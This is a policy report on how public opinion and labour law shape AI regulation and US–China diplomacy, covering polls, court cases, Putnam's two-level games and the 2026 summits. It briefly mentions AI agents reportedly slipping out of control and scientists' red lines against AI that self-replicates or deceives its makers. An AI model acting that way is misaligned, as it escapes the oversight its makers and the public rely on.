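American voters can punish politicians over AI directly, and in 2026 candidates expected them to. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, finds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that any strong new law would still need President Trump's signature.

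The main federal proposal on layoffs would only collect information. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Large companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many posts they had left unfilled because of AI. The bill's purpose resembles that of the Chinese survey of jobs created and replaced, but employers would be legally required to answer.

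Several states have tried to go further:

- New York has asked employers since March 2025 to declare on their mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. Press reports during the first year found that none had said yes, although executives were happy to credit AI for job cuts when they spoke to investors.
- California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on software when they discipline or dismiss people, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
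- A California state senator, Eloise Gómez Reyes, proposed in 2026 that employers should give 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by AI. Federal law requires 60 days for most mass layoffs, whatever the reason.

New state laws on the most powerful AI models in New York, California and Illinois cover safety but not the jobs that AI might replace. Under New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028, and California protects employees who report dangers. Americans worry about both safety and jobs, but legislators have so far found it easier to regulate a handful of AI companies than every employer who buys their products.

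American unions have won more concrete limits on automation than legislators have enacted. In October 2024 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days, partly over automation, and their new contract rules out fully automated port equipment. Hollywood writers won a clause in 2023 that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and most office workers who use AI every day are not members.

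Taxi drivers in New York had more success than those in Wuhan. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in parts of the state outside New York City. Drivers' groups and the transport workers' union opposed the plan, and within weeks she withdrew it because it lacked support in the legislature. The drivers could lobby openly and their representatives could offer votes, so the dispute ended before the robotaxis arrived.

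Courts help American workers less than they helped Zhou. Most Americans work at will, so a company can normally replace an employee with software and dismiss her the same day. Lawsuits over AI at work therefore tend to allege discrimination. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants over 40 to sue together in *Mobley v. Workday*. They claim that Workday's screening software rejected them because of their age.

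### Workers' rights in Europe and Britain

The European Union regulates how employers use AI to manage workers, but it has no special rule for employers who use AI to replace them. The AI Act of 2024 treats software for hiring, promoting, monitoring and dismissing workers as high-risk. Employers must tell staff before using such a system, and a person must oversee it. The Act also bans most software that reads employees' emotions at work. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

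Delivery riders also prompted new rules in Europe. In 2021, the same year as the Chinese rules, Spain made platforms tell workers' representatives how their algorithms affect pay and conditions. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a rider.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI depend on redundancy law. Across the EU, employers planning mass redundancies must first consult workers' representatives, whatever the reason for the cuts. France allows dismissals because of technological change, but the employer must first try to retrain the worker and look for another post. Chinese judges treat AI as an unlawful ground for dismissal unless the employer has tried those things.

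European courts have also ruled on cases like those in Beijing and Hangzhou. In 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas, Spain, found that a company had acted unfairly when it dismissed an administrative worker because a software robot could do her tasks more cheaply. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had started to use them before it finished consulting its works council. Chinese workers can claim compensation after a dismissal, but they have no independent representatives who could stop the software before anyone is dismissed.

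Britain has no statute on AI at work. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, published a draft bill in 2024 that would have given workers the right to an explanation and a human review when AI makes decisions about them, but the government has not adopted it. From January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 will let employees claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. This will help people early in their careers, the group whose jobs the British public worries about most. But an employer can still make someone redundant because software does the work, as long as the employer follows a fair procedure and considers them for other posts.

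## Public opinion and international agreements on AI safety

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Two months later, according to the US Treasury secretary, their leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither step requires companies to slow AI development or employers to keep workers, so neither government had to ask its public to give anything up. An agreement limiting the most powerful systems would require much greater sacrifices, and public opinion would matter more.

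### Two-level games

In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game that leaders play at two tables at once. They bargain with foreign governments at one table. The people whose approval they need at home, such as legislators, party colleagues, unions and companies, sit at the other. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the range of deals that this home audience would accept. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

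Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how much access inspectors get to AI laboratories, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). The American public distrusts Chinese promises and will accept nothing below 40. The Chinese public fears spying and will accept nothing above 50. The negotiators can settle anywhere between 40 and 50. If bad news about China then raises the American minimum to 60, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one.

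Domestic opposition can also help a negotiator. If the Americans can show that the Senate would reject anything below 48, the Chinese must accept a figure between 48 and 50 or get no deal. The advantage disappears if the opposition is so strong that no deal is acceptable to both sides.

Whether people accept a treaty also depends on what they expect to happen without one. They should be more willing to accept a costly treaty if they think an uncontrolled race could kill them than if they think AI is going well. By that reasoning, American fear makes a treaty easier to reach and Chinese optimism makes it harder. But this assumes that both publics have similar influence over their governments.

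### How each country approves an agreement

A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one. Presidents often avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, which the next president can cancel. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader means to keep a promise but can't get it approved at home. Chinese negotiators have good reason to worry about this, and therefore to care what American voters think.

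In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties, and in practice it does not vote down what the leadership has signed. The groups whose opinions matter are mostly inside the state: ministries, the security services, the army and, to some extent, the big technology companies.

Chinese public opinion affects international agreements mainly through nationalism, which the government can partly control. *Powerful Patriots* (2014), by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, compares two crises. Beijing allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but held protesters back in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Allowing protests shows foreign governments that Beijing can't easily back down, while stopping them leaves it room to compromise.

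Chinese leaders can therefore widen the range of deals they could accept by changing what state media say before a summit. But Chinese schools and media have long taught that technological weakness led to national humiliation, so a limit on AI that looked like an American attempt to hold China back would be hard to present as a success.

Weak public pressure in China may make it easier for Beijing to sign a treaty, but it also makes a Chinese promise less convincing abroad. No opposition party, free newspaper or independent court in China could expose or punish the government for cheating, so Americans would want more inspection, which raises their minimum in the example above.

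### Americans on the race with China

In June 2026, 43% of American adults said it was extremely or very important that the US be the world leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. The table shows how the 3,488 respondents' answers varied. Its party groups include people who lean towards a party.

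| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Aged 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Aged 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Republicans | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats | 34% | 29% |

Young Americans, who are the most afraid of losing their jobs to AI, care least about winning the AI race. The oldest Americans care most about it, but in the 2025 survey of all 50 states they were also the most worried that federal AI rules would be too weak.

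An earlier survey by RAND, an American research institute, found stronger feelings. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. When RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% again chose 6 or more.

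RAND takes this as a "resounding yes" to the Trump administration's view that the US must win. The question doesn't fully support that reading, because people can call leadership important without being willing to give up anything for it. RAND did not ask what they would give up, such as safety testing or jobs.

RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in AI, even after controlling for sex, education and age. But they were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that this worry comes from people's general view of China rather than from fear of AI. If so, American support for an AI agreement may depend more on trade, Taiwan and spying scandals than on what people learn about AI.

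Polls differ on whether Americans think China or the US leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the US was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. In a poll by the London consultancy Public First, which Chen (2026) describes in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, 51% of Americans put the US ahead and 24% put China ahead. The two polls came out within weeks of each other. Question wording and samples probably explain the difference, and many people may have no firm opinion.

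The leading American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones. President Trump said in July that "We're leading China" and that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period", according to Seth and Quaggin in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

Beliefs about which country leads in AI could raise or lower support for a pause. People who think the US is behind may oppose a pause because it would leave the US in second place, or welcome one because it would stop China from pulling further ahead. People who think the US is ahead may want to keep going, or may feel that the country can slow down without losing its lead. Pollsters would have to ask about a pause and about the race in the same survey to find out which view is more common.

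### Chinese views of the United States

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, two American non-profits, published a survey of Chinese opinion on foreign affairs in September 2025. Broomby (2025) reports in *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* that only 17% of respondents saw the US as a friend of China, the lowest share for any country in the survey. 57% saw a possible conflict with the US over Taiwan as a major threat, and 55% saw economic competition with the US as one.

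Most respondents still didn't want confrontation. 61% said China should balance friendly cooperation with Washington against limiting US power, as appropriate. That answer is close to official policy, so some respondents may have chosen it because it was safe. On China's role in the world, 48% wanted it to share leadership and 41% wanted it to be dominant.

People who thought the US was economically stronger were more likely to favour friendly cooperation, while those who thought China was stronger were more likely to want to limit American power. The survey did not ask about AI, but if the same pattern holds for AI, Chinese support for a deal would fall as Chinese models catch up.

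This general distrust doesn't rule out support for cooperation on AI in particular. Most of the Tsinghua and Peking University students surveyed in 2024 doubted that AI could be safe without such cooperation, and respondents to Tsinghua's 2025 national survey thought some cooperation with the US on technology was possible.

### Trust in other countries' rules

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the median, which is the figure for the middle country when the countries are ranked.

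| Regulator | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead is only partly due to Europeans' trust in it, since the median share who trusted it was 54% in the nine member states and 48% elsewhere. Public First measured trust in each country's AI models rather than its regulators, subtracting the share who distrusted the models from the share who trusted them. Japan came first with +22, the US second with +16 and China tenth with –8. Public First covered 15 countries and, like Pew, did not poll in China, so neither survey shows whether Chinese people would trust American rules.

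Other countries' distrust would be a problem for any agreement that relied on China or the US to police itself, but less of a problem if outsiders could check compliance. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow worked for decades using inspections and satellite photographs, with little trust on either side. Compliance is harder to check for AI than for missiles because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a shopping site.

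People in many countries trust the EU more than either the US or China, which is an argument for giving a European or international body a role in any inspections. However, Chinese leaders might see a European inspector as an American ally.

### Whether worry about jobs could unite the two countries

Many people in both countries worry that AI will hurt workers, so jobs could seem a natural subject for cooperation. There is also an economic case, because a company that keeps its staff while a foreign rival replaces them with AI may lose customers, and governments fear the same for whole industries. If both countries required, say, three months' notice before replacing someone with AI, neither would put its companies at a disadvantage to the other's. Since 1919, members of the International Labour Organization have agreed minimum standards on working conditions for similar reasons.

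A country can protect its workers without other countries' consent. Chinese courts awarded money to workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and New York's governor withdrew a robotaxi plan. A treaty is more valuable against dangers that cross borders, such as losing control of a powerful AI system, where one country's mistake could harm everyone.

Chinese people also mainly expect AI to harm their own jobs, while Americans mainly expect it to harm the job market as a whole. Chinese workers may therefore want compensation and retraining, and Americans may want companies to keep jobs in the US. A US politician can meet that demand more easily with tariffs on Chinese robots than with an agreement with China.

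Worry about jobs seems more likely to lead to protection at home than to a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had only a slight preference for international rules on AI at work. American and Chinese officials started talking about AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, but neither government's account of the resulting agreement mentions employment.

### Low concern in China, high concern in America

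If few Chinese people fear extinction from AI, Chinese leaders are under little public pressure to sign a treaty to prevent it. American campaigners who want Beijing to accept limits on AI have no large movement in China to work with. Chinese citizens would also be less likely to complain if their government signed an agreement and then ignored it.

Low concern also leaves Chinese leaders free to act, because few people in China feel strongly about AI risk either way. Chinese people want their government to regulate AI, so a treaty that Xi Jinping presented as Chinese leadership on AI safety would probably meet little opposition. Elite scientists have argued for AI safety for years, and Xi called at two summits with Trump for AI to stay under human control. Low public concern so far seems not to have kept Beijing from talking about safety, but no summit has yet tested whether it would accept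 a limit that hurt its own companies.

High concern about AI could make Americans more cautious or more determined to win, and polls suggest that many feel both. In June 2026, 77% told Pew that it was at least somewhat important for the US to lead in AI. In September, 77% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should slow down or stop. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 54% would have held both views.

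These views conflict only if the US slows down alone. People who want to slow down and stay ahead have a reason to support an agreement that slows China too. But if they doubt that China would comply, they have just as good a reason to reject it and want the US to build faster. American opinion therefore depends largely on whether people think a deal with China is enforceable, and neither poll included a question about that.

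Company executives express a similar conflict. The paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development in a discussion at that year's World Economic Forum, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people in both the US and China would support an agreement on AI, or a joint pause, between the two countries. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest, but their proposals describe the rules only as "international" and don't say which countries take part. An American might support rules written with Germany and Japan but reject the same rules if China had helped to write them.

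Questions about global bans have a similar weakness. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support with statements such as "I support a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans. The word "global" implies that every country would comply, so a respondent could agree and still oppose a real treaty that China or the US might break.

Researchers have tested public support for climate agreements in more detail. In a 2013 article, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve described a conjoint experiment in the US, the UK, France and Germany that varied the cost, number of members, penalties and monitoring of proposed agreements. People preferred agreements that cost them less and that more countries joined. An AI version could vary whether the rival power signs, who inspects, what happens to countries that cheat and how much the deal would reduce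 jobs or growth. Researchers would need to run it in China as well, where the safest answer for respondents is to support what the government has already proposed.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who favoured solving global problems together, even at some cost to national sovereignty, had a stronger preference for international rules on AI. The preferences of wealthy, highly educated professionals did not differ significantly from everyone else's. Diplomats therefore can't assume that the people they are most likely to meet are more open to a treaty than the general public.

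The paper on agreements to limit AI proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks and how best to deal with them. According to the paper, the answers would probably be contradictory, but the survey could also find unexpected points of agreement. An expert survey would be easier to run than a public one, and the answers might matter more in China, where specialists advise the government.

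### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. Xi named it as one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate. Trump visited Beijing in the first half of 2026 and said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI.

China and the United States held the first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September 2026, just before Xi's visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Officials of the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

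During a three-day visit to Washington, Xi urged on 24 September that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

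Each government worded the agreement for its audience at home. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

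The leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The main reported result was an agreement on military AI. In a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives two descriptions of the agreement, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

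The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, and the second might cover only the start of an attack. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge builds on a narrower one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

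BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but gives no details. The phrase does not appear in the Reuters report, so the wider agreement is doubtful.

The United States and China continued to compete over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

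### Shanghai, the United Nations and Manchester

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that created it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai and says it will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Neither Xinhua nor China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names any Western country among them.

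China Economic Review describes the organisation as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. Much of the appeal for poorer members is access to the technology, and Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years. Indonesians are almost as excited about AI products as Chinese people are, so their government can join a body that promises more AI without having to calm public fears.

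In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The US told the UN that autumn that it rejected centralised global control of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against the panel's proposed membership. China has supported a leading role for the UN, a respectable position that requires little of it.

Britain wants an agreement that includes both powers. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" and said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global deal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name and four aims, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the "Manchester Compact":

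- people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers would be open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts could check how developers manage the risks
- the public could be confident that AI is a force for good

Washington and Beijing would find the independent checks the hardest part to accept, because the checks would let outsiders examine the companies at the centre of the race. None of the four aims concerns jobs, although Burnham mentioned creating good ones. The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

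### What scientists have signed together

Chinese and Western scientists have gone further than their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in 2023, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have discussed limits no AI system should cross. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" against AI that copies itself without permission, helps people build weapons of mass destruction or deceives its makers. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 asked developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them.

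In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Hinton, Bengio and Yao were among the signatories. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives the public a direct say in an agreement that would also bind China, but nobody has proposed a way to measure whether the Chinese public consents. A survey would be easy to run, but the results would largely reflect what the government had said beforehand.

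### Whether opinion moved any of these governments

There is little direct evidence that public opinion moved any government towards an international agreement. The clearest mismatch is between national leaders and their publics. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, though the Chinese public shows little fear of losing it, while Trump has resisted regulation even though about three-quarters of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

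Chinese public opinion doesn't explain China's new organisation either, since Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules. But the organisation's founding agreement, as Xinhua describes it, sets no limits on Chinese companies, so it doesn't conflict with that preference.

The same events may have influenced both governments and the public, so the polls and the agreement could look like cause and effect even if neither led to the other. The September 2026 agreement came after weeks of warnings about AI agents slipping out of control and calls for stricter regulation by prominent people in technology and politics. Quinnipiac's poll on human survival dates from the same weeks. Bessent was working on the incident channel before Xi arrived, so the two governments probably reacted to the incidents rather than to voters' views of them.

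Public opinion may still limit what governments attempt. Everything Trump and Xi have agreed on so far is easy to defend in either country, because hardly anyone wants machines to start wars. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also supported international rules most strongly for warfare. This match between public opinion and the agreements may be a coincidence, since both armies have their own reasons to fear an accidental attack.

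Britain's government is the one that most plausibly followed public opinion. In February 2025 it joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, which China signed. By late 2026 it was leading a campaign for a stronger agreement. The British want international rules that put safety first, and their worry about AI grew in September 2026, the month Burnham first offered to broker a deal.

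Burnham gave other reasons, however, citing briefings from the AI Security Institute, conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry that officials suspected was aided by AI tools. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), his government also intends to seek international agreement before introducing an AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. If it wanted mainly to satisfy worried voters, it could have started with the domestic law, which doesn't require agreement from Trump or Xi.
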